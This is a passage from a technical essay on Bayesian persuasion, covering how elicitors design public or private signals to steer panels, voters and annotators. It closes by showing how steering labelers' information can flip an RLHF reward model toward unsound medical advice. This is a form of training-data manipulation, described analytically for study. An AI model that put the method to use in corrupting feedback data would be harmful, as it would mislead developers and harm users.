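So far the agency has cared about the average share of yes answers, but often all that matters in a consultation is whether most people said yes. On the panel above, the single test that maximizes the average share produces a yes majority 40% of the time. A more lenient test is passed 60% of the time, and a pass brings the posterior to exactly 50%. Half of the panel then says yes, so if a tie counts as approval, the agency wins 60% of the time, though the average share is only 30%.

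A small example shows what private signals add. Suppose three panelists each have a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, and the agency needs two of them to say yes. Assume for now that they answer sincerely, meaning each says yes whenever her own posterior reaches her threshold. With the best public test, all three say yes 60% of the time and no the other 40%.

The agency can do better with the following private signals. If the assistant is reliable, all three panelists see a pass. If it is unreliable, then with probability 9/14 two panelists chosen at random see a pass and the third sees a fail, and otherwise all three see a fail. A given panelist sees a pass for an unreliable assistant with probability 9/14 × 2/3 = 3/7, the same as under the best public test. Her posterior after a pass is therefore still 50%, and she says yes. But the chance of a yes majority is now

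0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 75%

The expected share of yes answers remains 0.3 × 1 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 60%.

Private signals cannot raise the expected share of panelists who say yes, because that share is the average of the three panelists' chances of saying yes, and Bayes plausibility caps each chance at 60%. The chance of a majority also depends on which panelists say yes together. When an unreliable assistant passes the public test, it wins all three votes, although two would be enough. Private signals can persuade only two panelists at a time, so unreliable assistants win a majority more often. With more panelists of the same kind, the agency can avoid wasting almost any votes, and its chance of a majority approaches 90%. If it needed all three panelists to agree, it would have no votes to spare and could do no better than 60%.

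The agency has to coordinate the signals to get this result. If it drew the three signals independently, each with a 3/7 chance of a pass for an unreliable assistant, its chance of a majority would be about 58%, less than with the public test. On a large panel it would be only about 30%, because the share approving an unreliable assistant would almost always be close to 43%. Independent signals help in a large population only if they persuade more than half of it in the unfavorable state. The individually tailored tests from the earlier panel barely meet this condition, since 51% of the panel approves an unreliable assistant. Everyone approves a reliable one, so the agency almost always wins if the panel is large enough.

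Majority rule is one case in which the sender's payoff does not rise in proportion to the share of people persuaded. Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, studies a sender who can either broadcast a signal to everyone or give it to a few people in a social network, who pass it on if it persuades them. In the network, some people never receive the signal, so the absence of good news is weaker evidence of bad news. The sender can therefore release good news more often without losing those who already believed, but fewer people see each piece of it, which makes the outcome less risky. A sender who cares only about the average share, or who likes risk, does at least as well by broadcasting, unless skeptics are sufficiently better connected than believers. A risk-averse sender, for whom moving from 20% to 40% support is worth more than moving from 60% to 80%, may prefer the network.

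### Public persuasion of voters

A single rational respondent can protect herself from a signal by ignoring it, but a voter cannot make the other voters ignore it.

In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) model a politician who designs a pilot test of a proposal. Everyone sees the result, and the proposal passes if enough voters approve. In their opening example, there are three voters and three equally likely states. Each voter gains 1.1 from the proposal in a different state and loses 1 in the other two. Without information, each expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If the test fully reveals the state, two of the three voters always learn that they would lose, so the proposal fails.

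The politician's best test instead reveals one state that has not occurred. Suppose it rules out the state in which voter C would gain. Voters A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes. Whichever state the test rules out, two voters face these odds and vote yes. The proposal therefore always passes, although two of the three voters always lose from it, and all three would be better off in expectation without the test.

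Alonso and Câmara call this targeting different winning coalitions. They prove that under simple majority rule, at least a majority of voters do no better with the politician's test than they would voting on their prior beliefs alone, and they may do worse. If enough voters to pass the proposal were strictly better off, the politician could make the test less informative, get the proposal approved more often and still keep their votes. Voters can be harmed even when their interests are not opposed. In another of their examples, all three voters rank the states in the same order and would vote the same way if they knew the true state, yet two are strictly worse off because the test gives them only partial information, on which the voters disagree about how to vote.

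A stricter voting rule can therefore give voters better information. If the politician needs more votes, she must run a more revealing test to convince people who are harder to persuade. But a strict rule may also block good proposals. When voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full information, every voter weakly prefers unanimity to any other rule. Voters can commit to a voting rule more easily than to a promise to reject any proposal that comes without a fully revealing test. Alonso and Câmara doubt that such a promise would work, because after a good but imperfect test the majority would want to approve the proposal anyway.

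Instead of using a test, the politician could privately show the state to an endorser whose preferences the voters know, and let the endorser advise them. If she can choose any endorser, she does as well as she would with her best test. The best endorser is less biased toward the proposal than she is, but more biased than the voters. By analogy, an agency might steer a citizens' panel by choosing which expert testifies, even if the expert acts independently.

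### Private messages to voters

With private messages, an elicitor can win a combination of votes that no public message could. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters, two candidates and three equally likely states. The elicitor wants the first candidate to win and needs four votes. Voters 1 and 2 gain 1/2 from that candidate in state A and lose 1 in the other states. Voters 3 and 4 have the same payoffs with state B in place of A, and voters 5 and 6 with state C. Voter 7 gains 1/2 in every state.

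The candidate cannot win this election under any public signal. Voters 1 and 2 support the candidate only if they put the probability of state A at 2/3 or more, and each of the other pairs has the same threshold for its own state. Two states cannot both have a probability of at least 2/3, so at most one pair joins voter 7, and the candidate gets at most three votes.

With private signals the sender always wins. In each state, it recommends the candidate to the three voters who would gain and to one of the other four, chosen at random. Voter 1 therefore receives the recommendation every time in state A, and a quarter of the time in each of states B and C. After receiving it, she puts the probability of state A at

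1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

which is just enough for her to follow it. The candidate gets exactly four votes in every state. Full disclosure would have given three, so the sender needs to change only one vote in seven to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

Castiglioni and Gatti also consider messages that are the same within an electoral district but differ between districts, as with local newspapers. If there is only one district, these messages are public signals, so they can fail just as badly.

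Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, study how private messages affect a large electorate whose members have some information of their own. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose one of two options, A and B, is better for everyone, and each voter has independent information that points to the better option 55% of the time. A single voter is then right 55% of the time, but a majority of a very large electorate is almost always right.

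A social media platform that wants A to win now sends each voter a message. If A is better, it tells every voter so. If B is better, it tells each voter the truth with probability 30% and says A is better with probability 70%, drawing independently for each voter. The voters know this rule. After a message in favor of A, a voter whose own information also favored A puts the probability that A is better at 64%, and one whose information favored B puts it at 54%, so both vote for A. When B is better, about 70% of voters choose A, and A wins. A single voter deciding alone would have chosen B in 30% of those cases, so the majority now does worse than an individual.

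The platform can also make A win with messages that falsely support B more often than A. Suppose it sends the message "B is better" 47% of the time when A is better and 57% of the time when B is better. A message for B is too weak to change the vote of someone whose own information favors A, but a message for A is just strong enough to win over someone whose own information favors B. B therefore gets votes only from people whose own information and message both favor it. They make up about 21% of the electorate when A is better and 31% when B is better, so A wins in both cases. An observer who only counted the messages on each side could not tell which option the platform was promoting.

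Better-informed voters are harder to manipulate. Let a be the accuracy of their own information. If the platform always tells the truth when A is better, its false messages for A can reach at most (1 − a)/a of voters when B is better and still convince those whose information favors B. This share falls below half once a exceeds 2/3. The platform can then win only by using messages that favor B without proving it is better. For both kinds of message to have the effect it needs, it must send the message for B at least a fraction a of the time when B is better. At least a² of the electorate then has both information and a message favoring B. Once a exceeds √2/2, or about 71%, this is a majority, and no scheme of independent messages can guarantee that A wins.

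### Voters who ask when their vote matters

These examples assume that people vote sincerely. Gradwohl and colleagues defend this assumption for large elections, where each voter knows that her vote is very unlikely to decide the result. It is also plausible for polls and labeling tasks, where people report their own view. A member of a small committee may reason differently. Her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, in which case economists call her pivotal, so she should ask what she would believe if they were split.

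The 75% scheme for three panelists fails under this reasoning. When the assistant is reliable, all three see a pass, so no single vote changes the outcome. When exactly two see a pass, the assistant is unreliable. A panelist who sees a pass can therefore change the outcome only when she should say no. If she cares about the panel's decision and expects the others to vote sincerely, she will vote no.

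*Persuading Strategic Voters* shows that, in general, when the sender chooses the best private messages for sincere voters, voting sincerely is not in any voter's interest. It also shows that if the rule does not require unanimity, no voter is ever pivotal under the best messages that make sincere voting an equilibrium. With three panelists, the sender can then produce only three yes votes or none, so the chance of a yes majority falls back to the 60% of the public test. With five panelists, the sender can produce four yes votes for an unreliable assistant instead of the minimum of three, so that no single vote decides the outcome. The chance of a yes majority is then 67.5%, compared with 80% if the panelists were sincere.

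Bergemann and Morris developed a general method for finding what an elicitor can achieve in such settings. The analyst treats each signal as a recommended answer and checks whether each respondent wants to follow her own recommendation if the others follow theirs. If a rule linking states to recommendations passes this check, it is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The set of these equilibria contains every pattern of behavior that some information structure could produce in some equilibrium. The 75% scheme passes the check if panelists care only about giving the right answer themselves, but fails if they care about the panel's decision. How much an elicitor can achieve with private signals therefore depends on what respondents think their answers are for.

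Strategic voting does not always protect the group. If everyone votes yes whatever they see, no single vote can change the outcome, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, find that this is the sender's best equilibrium and call it unappealing. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, study large majority elections in which strategic voters have private information. Without a manipulator, a version of Condorcet's theorem holds. A manipulator who gives voters additional private information can produce any outcome in each state in some equilibrium, though voters may settle on a different one. Bayes plausibility limits how much a message can shift beliefs on average, but it does not put the same limit on what voters infer from being pivotal.

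Equilibria in which people vote yes without thinking their vote matters are harder to sustain if voting yes hurts them personally. For example, a legislator whose yes vote would anger her constituents would vote no if her vote could never be decisive. In *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), voters differ in how much a yes vote hurts them, and the sender messages them privately. Those who are hurt less are more likely to vote for the sender's option when it is the wrong choice. The option passes more often than it would if the sender could not message voters privately. But Chan and colleagues show that it cannot be certain to pass if no voter, deciding alone, would choose it without persuasion.

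*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) explains how a sender keeps the support of such voters. The messages create several winning coalitions, and a voter who belongs to more than one cannot tell from her own message which has formed. This works only if the signals are correlated, which may explain why *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) reaches the opposite ranking and finds that private persuasion of a committee leaves the sender no better off, and possibly worse off. According to Zhang, the private signals in an earlier version of that paper were independent draws.

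### Choosing the distribution of preferences itself

In all of these models, the thresholds stay fixed and the elicitor changes only what people believe. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) instead lets an elite choose the distribution of support directly, at a cost. The model does not specify how the elite does this, but the paper mentions information, rewards for compliance and schooling as possible channels, so it covers more than information design. A cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the shift, rather than Bayes plausibility, limits the elite's power.

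In each period, the elite wants one of two policies and needs majority support to enact it. Its preferred policy may change between periods, while public opinion stays where the elite last left it. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split. When opinion is near 50%, a small shift that takes little effort is enough to reverse the majority if the elite changes its mind.

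Suppose that enacting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite and that moving support by x costs 10x². Today 70% of the public supports the policy the elite wants, and tomorrow the elite is equally likely to want the same policy or the opposite one. If it does nothing today, it has an even chance of paying 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 tomorrow to bring support down to 50%, which is 0.2 on average. If it instead lowers support to about 63% today, it pays 0.04 now and an average of 0.09 tomorrow. The elite therefore expects to spend less in total if it weakens the majority that agrees with it today.

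Kunievsky argues that AI lowers the cost of persuasion. In the model, a single elite would then push opinion toward an even split more quickly. The model assumes this fall in costs, so the forecast depends on how much AI actually lowers them. "Polarization" here means only that support is close to 50%, regardless of how strongly people hold their views or how much they dislike the other side.

When two opposed elites alternate in power, the prediction is less clear. An evenly split public is easy to move, but it is also easy for the rival to win back. Each elite therefore has some reason to push opinion into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region, where reversing it would cost the rival too much. With the persuasion costs in the example, a rival who gains 1 from enacting the opposite policy once would not find it worthwhile to reverse a majority of more than about 82%. Lower persuasion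 costs can make the public either more divided or more united, depending on where opinion starts and how strong each incentive is.

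## Theory: what the elicitor must know and compute

The designs so far could be calculated by hand because there were only two states and the panels were simple. With more states or more possible answers, an elicitor needs a general method. The elicitor also needs accurate beliefs about the respondents, because some of the best designs fail completely if those beliefs are slightly wrong.

### The design as a linear program

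An elicitor never needs more signals than there are answers, so it can treat each signal as a recommended answer. Its unknowns are the probabilities π(a|ω) of recommending answer a in state ω. Let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, v(a,ω) the respondent's payoff from answer a in that state, and u(a,ω) the elicitor's payoff. In the form used by Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, the elicitor chooses the probabilities that

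maximize Σ_ω Σ_a μ(ω) π(a|ω) u(a,ω)

subject to Σ_ω μ(ω) π(a|ω) [v(a,ω) − v(b,ω)] ≥ 0 for every pair of answers a and b

with the probabilities in each state adding up to 1. The second line contains the obedience constraints. They require that a respondent who receives the recommendation a does at least as well with a as with any other answer b. Bayes' rule would divide every term in a constraint by the overall probability of that recommendation, but this doesn't affect the sign, so it can be left out. The unknowns are then only multiplied by known numbers and added up, which makes this a linear program. Standard software solves such programs quickly. With ten states and five answers, for example, there are 50 unknowns and 20 obedience constraints. If the two parties hold different priors, the elicitor's goes into the objective and the respondent's into the constraints.

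In the example with a single panelist, let a yes be worth 1 to her if the assistant is reliable and −1 if it is not, and let a no be worth 0. Let x and y be the probabilities that the agency recommends yes for a reliable and an unreliable assistant, respectively. With a prior of 30%, the agency maximizes 0.3x + 0.7y subject to 0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0, with x and y between 0 and 1. The constraint on a recommended no holds automatically. The feasible points form a triangle, and a linear program like this one always has an optimal solution at a corner. The corner (0, 0) is silence, with 0% approval; (1, 0) is full disclosure, with 30%; and (1, 3/7) is the best test, with 60%.

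### Why a population is harder

A public signal has to recommend a list of answers, one for each respondent. With two answers and 30 respondents there are more than a billion lists, and the problem needs a separate unknown for each list in each state. It is still a linear program, but it soon becomes too large to write down.

*Persuading Voters: It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) shows that an elicitor who wants one candidate to get at least k votes can compute the best private signals in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of states, candidates and voters. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and candidates, that each voter's payoff depends only on her own vote and the state, and that everyone shares a known prior. The elicitor must also know the voters' payoffs and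 be able to commit.

The shortcut works because a voter who sees only her own signal cares only about how often she gets each recommendation in each state. The elicitor can choose these chances voter by voter and then coordinate the signals. Suppose there are n voters, each with some chance of voting yes in a given state. The highest possible probability of at least k yes votes is the smallest of the values

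(sum of the n − m lowest chances) / (k − m), for m = 0, 1, ..., k − 1

or 1 if they are all larger. The reason is that even if the m voters most likely to say yes all do so, the elicitor still needs k − m votes from the rest. For the three panelists who each approve an unreliable assistant with probability 3/7, the formula gives 9/14 for m = 0 and 6/7 for m = 1. The smaller value, 9/14, is the one behind the 75% majority in the earlier example.

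The same paper gives a polynomial-time method for plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins. If the elicitor's objective depends on the vote counts in some other way, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time as long as the number of answers is fixed. For arbitrary objectives, the problem remains largely intractable even with private signals.

For public signals, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fraction of the best winning probability, however small, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even with two candidates. The proof starts from the problem of finding k sets in a collection that share at least q elements, which is known to be hard. Each element becomes a state, and each set becomes a voter who says yes only if she is almost certain that the true state belongs to her set. A second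 group of voters ensures that the elicitor can win only with a signal that leaves exactly q states equally likely. Such a signal wins only if k of the sets contain all q states. A method that guaranteed even a tiny fraction of the best probability would show whether that probability is above zero, and so would solve the original problem.

This is a worst-case result that requires both many states and many voters. If there are few voters, the elicitor can write out the full program. If there are only two states, as on the health panel, each posterior is a single number, and the elicitor only has to check the values at which some panelist changes her answer. Where the problem is hard, an elicitor who can send private messages has a more powerful tool and an easier calculation than one who cannot.

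### Settling for almost optimal

An elicitor can make the public problem easier by accepting a slightly worse design and assuming that respondents are slightly compliant. Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2015), in *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling*, do this by limiting the posteriors that the elicitor considers. Drawing s states at random from any posterior and recording how often each came up gives a coarse posterior, in which every probability is a multiple of 1/s. If s is large enough, replacing the original posterior with the coarse one barely changes most voters' expected payoffs. The elicitor can therefore consider only coarse posteriors and again use a linear program to choose how often to produce each, so that they average to the prior. The required s depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of voters or states.

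Voters close to their threshold are a problem for the method, because a small change in belief can reverse their answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that a voter says yes whenever she expects to lose at most δ by doing so. The method then comes within ε of the highest expected share of yes answers that the elicitor could get without this assumption. For fixed δ and ε the running time is polynomial, but it can still be very long. With ten states and both tolerances set at 0.1, the proof requires s = 600, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ coarse posteriors, compared with 601 for two states. If the elicitor wants a majority, Cheng and colleagues also have to count the vote as won when the share of yes answers falls short of one half by at most δ.

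In *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020) study the case where the elicitor must reach the exact number of votes. They call a design ε-persuasive if no respondent could gain more than ε by ignoring a recommendation. Their method runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. It handles any finite number of answers and any objective that the elicitor can evaluate efficiently. They also show that, for a small enough ε, no method can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Under this hypothesis, assuming that voters will follow recommendations despite a small loss is not enough to make the exact majority problem solvable in polynomial time. The 2015 method also relaxes the number of votes.

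Assuming compliance also makes the elicitor look more powerful. If the single panelist tolerated an ε of 0.05, the agency could raise her approval rate from 60% to 65%. But if the agency relied on that tolerance and she had none, she would reject the assistant every time.

### When the elicitor is wrong about respondents

These programs require the elicitor to know the respondents' prior and payoffs, and they assume that respondents have no other source of information.

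Suppose first that the agency is wrong about the prior. It believes the panelist's prior is 30% and uses the test that passes an unreliable assistant 3/7 of the time, but her prior is actually 29%. After a pass, her posterior is

0.29 / (0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7) ≈ 48.8%

so she says no. After a fail she also says no, so approval falls from 60% to zero. Full disclosure would have won 30%, assuming that 30% of such assistants really are reliable. The collapse happens because the best design leaves her exactly indifferent after a pass. An error in the other direction does less damage. If her prior were 35%, the test would still win 60%, although a more lenient one could have won about 68%.

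The agency can protect itself with a stricter test. To persuade every panelist whose prior is at least p, it can pass unreliable assistants with probability p/(1 − p).

| Lowest prior the test allows for | Unreliable assistants that pass | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 29% | 41% | 59% |
| 25% | 33% | 53% |
| 20% | 25% | 48% |
| 10% | 11% | 38% |

Li and Lin give a repair that works for any finite number of states and answers. They shift each posterior slightly toward a belief at which the recommended answer is clearly best, and occasionally reveal the state so that the posteriors still average to the prior. The elicitor's loss is at most 6ε/(p₀²D), where ε is the total error in the estimated prior, p₀ is a lower bound on the respondent's prior for any state, and D measures how clearly each answer can be best. This bound is loose. For an error of one percentage point on the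 panel, it allows a loss greater than the elicitor's entire payoff, while the stricter test in the table lowers the payoff by less than two points. The bound is more useful when the elicitor can make ε very small.

A varied population makes these errors less harmful if the agency cares about the average share of yes answers. On the large panel described earlier, the best single test raises the posterior after a pass to 75%. If the panel's prior is 29% instead of 30%, the share saying yes after a pass drops only from 84.4% to about 83.3%. But if the agency needs a majority and uses the test that wins exactly half of the panel after a pass, the same error lowers that share to 48%, so the agency never gets its majority.

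An error about payoffs has the same effect as an error about the prior. If the single panelist's threshold is 52% instead of 50%, she rejects every assistant that passes the original test. With two states, the agency can't tell from her answers whether it misjudged her prior or her threshold, since a prior of 29% with a threshold of 50% produces the same answers as a prior of 30% with a threshold of about 51.2%. It doesn't need to know which it misjudged, because the same stricter test corrects both errors.

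Finally, the panelist may have other information. Suppose she also reads an independent review, which is positive for 60% of reliable assistants and 40% of unreliable ones. The agency doesn't know this and uses its original test. A pass brings her to 50%, and the review then moves her to 60% or 40%. She says yes only if the review is positive, so approval is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 30%

where the second 0.3 is the probability that an assistant is unreliable and passes. An agency that knew about the review would pass only two in seven unreliable assistants. A pass would then persuade her even after a negative review, and approval would be 50%. The outside source thus lowers the most the agency can achieve from 60% to 50%, and the agency's ignorance of it costs another 20 points.

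### Learning from repeated answers

An elicitor who asks the same kind of question many times can learn some of these quantities. Li and Lin study an elicitor who faces one respondent over T rounds, with a new state drawn each time. The elicitor knows the respondent's payoffs and the true probabilities of the states, but not her prior. Their example is a platform that sells access to language models and doesn't know how likely a customer thinks the model is to handle a request.

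Their method is a binary search. Suppose the agency knows only that the panelist's prior is between 20% and 40%. It starts with the test that passes 3/7 of unreliable assistants. After a pass, she says yes only if her prior is at least 30%, so her answer rules out half the range. The agency then adjusts the test and repeats. Ten answers, each following a pass, would narrow the range from 20 percentage points to about 0.02.

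A panelist who expects to be asked again may say no so that the agency thinks she is harder to persuade and gives her stricter, more informative tests. Li and Lin reduce this incentive by delaying any change to the test. The elicitor records her first answer to the relevant signal, then keeps the test unchanged for another m rounds, ignoring her answers, before adjusting it. If she discounts each successive round by a factor of γ, she can gain at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ) from a misleading answer, on a scale where a single round is worth at most 1. With γ = 0.9 and m = 50, that is less than 0.05. She may still mislead the elicitor when she is almost indifferent, but this causes only a small error in its estimate.

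Li and Lin measure the elicitor's loss by regret, the total shortfall compared with using the best single-round design from the start. Their method keeps regret within a constant multiple of (log T)²/(1 − γ), so the average shortfall per round soon becomes small. One factor of log T comes from the number of tests the elicitor runs, and the other from the wait after each test. An elicitor who knew the prior could sometimes do better than the best single-round design by threatening to stop providing information if the respondent ever ignored a recommendation. A second version of the method achieves the same rate against this more demanding benchmark.

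The number of rounds can still be large. Suppose there are two states, the panelist gives each a probability of at least 20%, and the agency wants to know her prior to within one percentage point. Li and Lin's upper bound is then about 17,000 rounds for γ = 0.9 and about 180,000 for γ = 0.99. They also show that if she is fully patient (γ = 1), no method can make the average shortfall disappear.

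Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study an elicitor facing a stream of people who each consult an outside source before choosing between two answers. The elicitor knows the prior and the payoffs, but it cannot see the source and knows only how many different signals the source can send. In each round it sees the state and the person's answer.

The review example shows how the elicitor can learn about such a source. Suppose the agency tries signals that, without the review, would give people different posteriors. When that posterior is below 40%, nobody says yes. At 40%, the share saying yes jumps to 60% for reliable assistants and 40% for unreliable ones, which are the probabilities of a positive review. At 60%, it jumps to 100% for both, because people with negative reviews also say yes. The agency can therefore infer how informative the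 reviews are from these jumps, without reading any reviews. With more states, Vurankaya and Topcu look for such jumps along a randomly chosen line through the space of posteriors instead of searching the whole space.

They prove that regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. The number of rounds spent learning is polynomial in the numbers of states and outside signals, but computing the final design from what was learned takes exponential time. They also assume that each person answers truthfully for their own round, without trying to influence later ones.

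Both methods suit a platform that asks similar questions thousands of times. An agency that convenes one panel for one decision cannot learn this way, so it must either estimate the panelists' beliefs beforehand or use a stricter test and accept lower approval rates.

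## Theory: from steered answers to a trained AI model

In the examples so far, the elicitor's work ended when people said yes. An AI developer goes on to fit a reward model to the answers and uses that model to train a system, so steered answers can affect people who never saw the elicitor's information.

No published paper appears to treat steering a population's answers and training a model on them as a single information design problem. In that problem, an elicitor chooses what the population sees so that its expressed preferences, and the model trained on them, meet some objective. The analysis here therefore combines research on the economics of persuasion and the statistics of learning from comparisons. The worked figures are the author's own calculations, not published results.

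### The closest existing work

In AI research, Dandekar and colleagues come close with their theory of labelers' beliefs, but their model has no elicitor who chooses signals to get a particular result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes RLHF when human evaluators observe only part of what an AI system did and the learning algorithm does not account for this. The rule that links what happened to what evaluators observe is formally an information structure, but it is part of the setting and nobody designs it.

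Other work gives the designer different tools or aims. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat the problem as one of incentives, with annotators who choose how much effort to make and whether to answer truthfully. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study a designer who wants people to learn about unfamiliar options before they state their values. The elicitor in *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) does have a favorite, but steers by choosing which parts of people's preferences to ask about. In one example, a single voter ranks option w first and all the others rank x first. If the voting rule fills in missing preferences by minimizing worst-case regret, the elicitor can make w win by asking for only part of the preferences.

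Economists have also begun to connect information design with language models. *Information Design with Large Language Models*, by Lin, Hossain and Chen, compiles a reading list on the subject. The themes in its abstract are using language models to elicit and communicate information, optimizing messages in natural language, and persuasion by language models; they do not include steering the people who label training data.

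### From label shares to a reward gap

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant should answer medical questions itself or refer users to a doctor, so it collects comparisons on many questions. The assistant's advice is sound on 30% of them, but annotators can't tell which without evidence. Each annotator picks the advice over the referral if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. An elicitor, perhaps a contractor who supplies the labels, designs a check of the advice and shows annotators the result. This is the earlier example with one panelist, repeated over many questions. Under full disclosure, 30% of the labels favor the advice. The elicitor's best design raises that share to 60%.

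Assume for now that the reward model has no input that separates sound advice from unsound advice, so it assigns one score to advising and one to referring. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator picks the advice is

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the score for advising minus the score for referring. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, comparisons can identify only such differences, because adding the same amount to both scores changes no probability.

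The developer picks the gap that makes the observed labels most likely. If a share s of the labels favors advice, the average log-likelihood is

s log σ(d) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(d))

Its derivative with respect to d is s − σ(d). The best fit therefore sets σ(d) equal to s, which gives

d = log(s / (1 − s))

The reward gap between advice and referral is the log-odds of the share of labels that favor advice. It is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 under full disclosure and log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 under the designed check. Because the gap changes sign, the reward model now ranks advice above referral, although the advice is no better.

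The next stage of training can magnify this change. In the standard objective that Liu and colleagues describe, the developer maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, scaled by τ, for moving away from a reference model. The trained model's odds of advising are then the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(d/τ). If the reference model advises half the time and τ is 1, the trained model reproduces the label shares, advising 30% of the time after full disclosure and 60% after the designed check. If τ is 0.1, it advises about 0.02% of the time after full disclosure and 98% after the designed check.

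Users can be worse off even when annotators are not. Annotators who see the designed check are still right 70% of the time, but the trained model has to act without it. If the model advises 98% of the time, it is right in only about 31% of cases. If the annotators had seen no check, they would always have picked the referral, and the model would have been right in 70% of cases.

### When the developer can observe the state

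The developer may have better data than this. For example, doctors might later verify the advice, so that the reward model can fit a separate gap for sound and unsound advice. When the advice is sound, every annotator picks it, and the fitted gap grows without limit unless the developer restrains it. When the advice is unsound, the check still passes it 3/7 of the time. The gap is then

log((3/7) / (4/7)) = log(3/4) = −0.29

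The gap now has the correct sign but is much smaller than it should be. Under full disclosure no annotator would pick unsound advice, so the gap would have no lower limit. To compare finite numbers, suppose annotators accidentally click the wrong option 5% of the time. The gap is then −2.94 under full disclosure and −0.26 under the designed check. Without these slips, the designed check gives a gap of −0.29, and the trained model gives unsound advice about 5% of the time if τ is 0.1 and 43% of the time if τ is 1.

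Even the sign of the gap is right only because these annotators were skeptical to begin with. If 40% of the advice were sound, as in the first panel example, the elicitor's best check would pass two thirds of the unsound advice. The gap would then be log 2 = +0.69, and the reward model would favor advice known to be unsound. With an approval threshold of 50%, the reward model does this whenever the prior probability that advice is sound is above one third.

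### Why label frequencies are the elicitor's target

Real reward models cover many questions at once and score answers by features that the questions share. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show which part of the labels then matters. In their model, a vector α_z records how the two options in question z differ in their features, and each person's utility is linear in those features. An AI model with parameters θ picks the first option with probability σ(α_z·θ). Its "impact" is

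ψ(θ) = E[α_z (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)]

averaged over the questions the model faces in use. A person with preference vector θ_n gains θ_n·ψ compared with a model that picks at random, so the impact contains everything needed to calculate anyone's welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the term anonymous RLHF for the usual practice of fitting one set of parameters to everyone's pooled labels without regard to who gave them. Let μ_z be the share of labels on question z that favor the first option. They prove that the impact of the trained model is

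ψ = E[α_z (μ_z − ½)]

The deployed model therefore has the same expected effect on each person as a procedure that picks a random labeler for each question and follows her choice. The proof generalizes the calculation for a single comparison. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, so E[α_z σ(α_z·θ)] equals E[α_z μ_z]. Substituting this into the definition of impact gives the result.

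Their model has no hidden state or beliefs, but adding them shows what an elicitor should aim for. Two information structures that produce the same label frequency on every question lead to models with the same impact. It makes no difference how sure the annotators were, why they chose as they did or which of them agreed with each other. If the elicitor values the impact at g·ψ for some weights g, question z contributes (μ_z − ½)(g·α_z) to its payoff. The elicitor should therefore make the label frequency μ_z as high as possible where g·α_z is positive and as low as possible where it is negative. On each question, this is the familiar problem of maximizing the average share of yes answers, or of no answers.

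Bayes plausibility limits which frequencies the elicitor can reach. For the annotators in the medical example, the elicitor can produce any share from 0 to 60%, and so any gap up to +0.41. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterizes which answer frequencies are consistent with some information structure, given a person's prior and utility. It also identifies conditions under which one information structure can account for choices in several decision problems. These conditions matter when an elicitor shows annotators a single briefing before a long series of questions, because the elicitor then cannot choose each frequency separately.

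Steering the labels on one question can also change the model's behavior on another when the two share features. Suppose half of the medical questions concern headaches and half concern rashes, and the reward model's features do not distinguish them. The elicitor steers only the headache labels, raising the share that favor advice from 30% to 60%, while the share for rashes stays at 30%. The fitted model then advises 45% of the time on both topics. To make the gap positive, the elicitor would have to steer more than two thirds of the questions.

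The formula for impact holds under three conditions: utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and training has reached a point where the derivative is zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that if training also changes the features, or if the features omit something people care about, the guarantees hold only approximately. The importance of frequencies depends less on these conditions. For a given set of questions, the labels enter the pooled log-likelihood only as counts for each option, so they affect the fit only through those counts. A developer who uses a small τ breaks the formula, because the model no longer picks options with probability σ(α_z·θ). Whether a frequency is above or below 50% then matters more to the elicitor than its exact size.

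Frequencies also don't show how the elicitor obtained them. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), developers typically collect such data without keeping annotator identifiers, so the data may hold as little as one bit per person. The paper proves that one comparison per person is enough to identify the average of a population's preferences but not how widely they vary, and that two are enough to identify the whole distribution. The proof assumes that the available comparisons are varied enough to test any combination of features.

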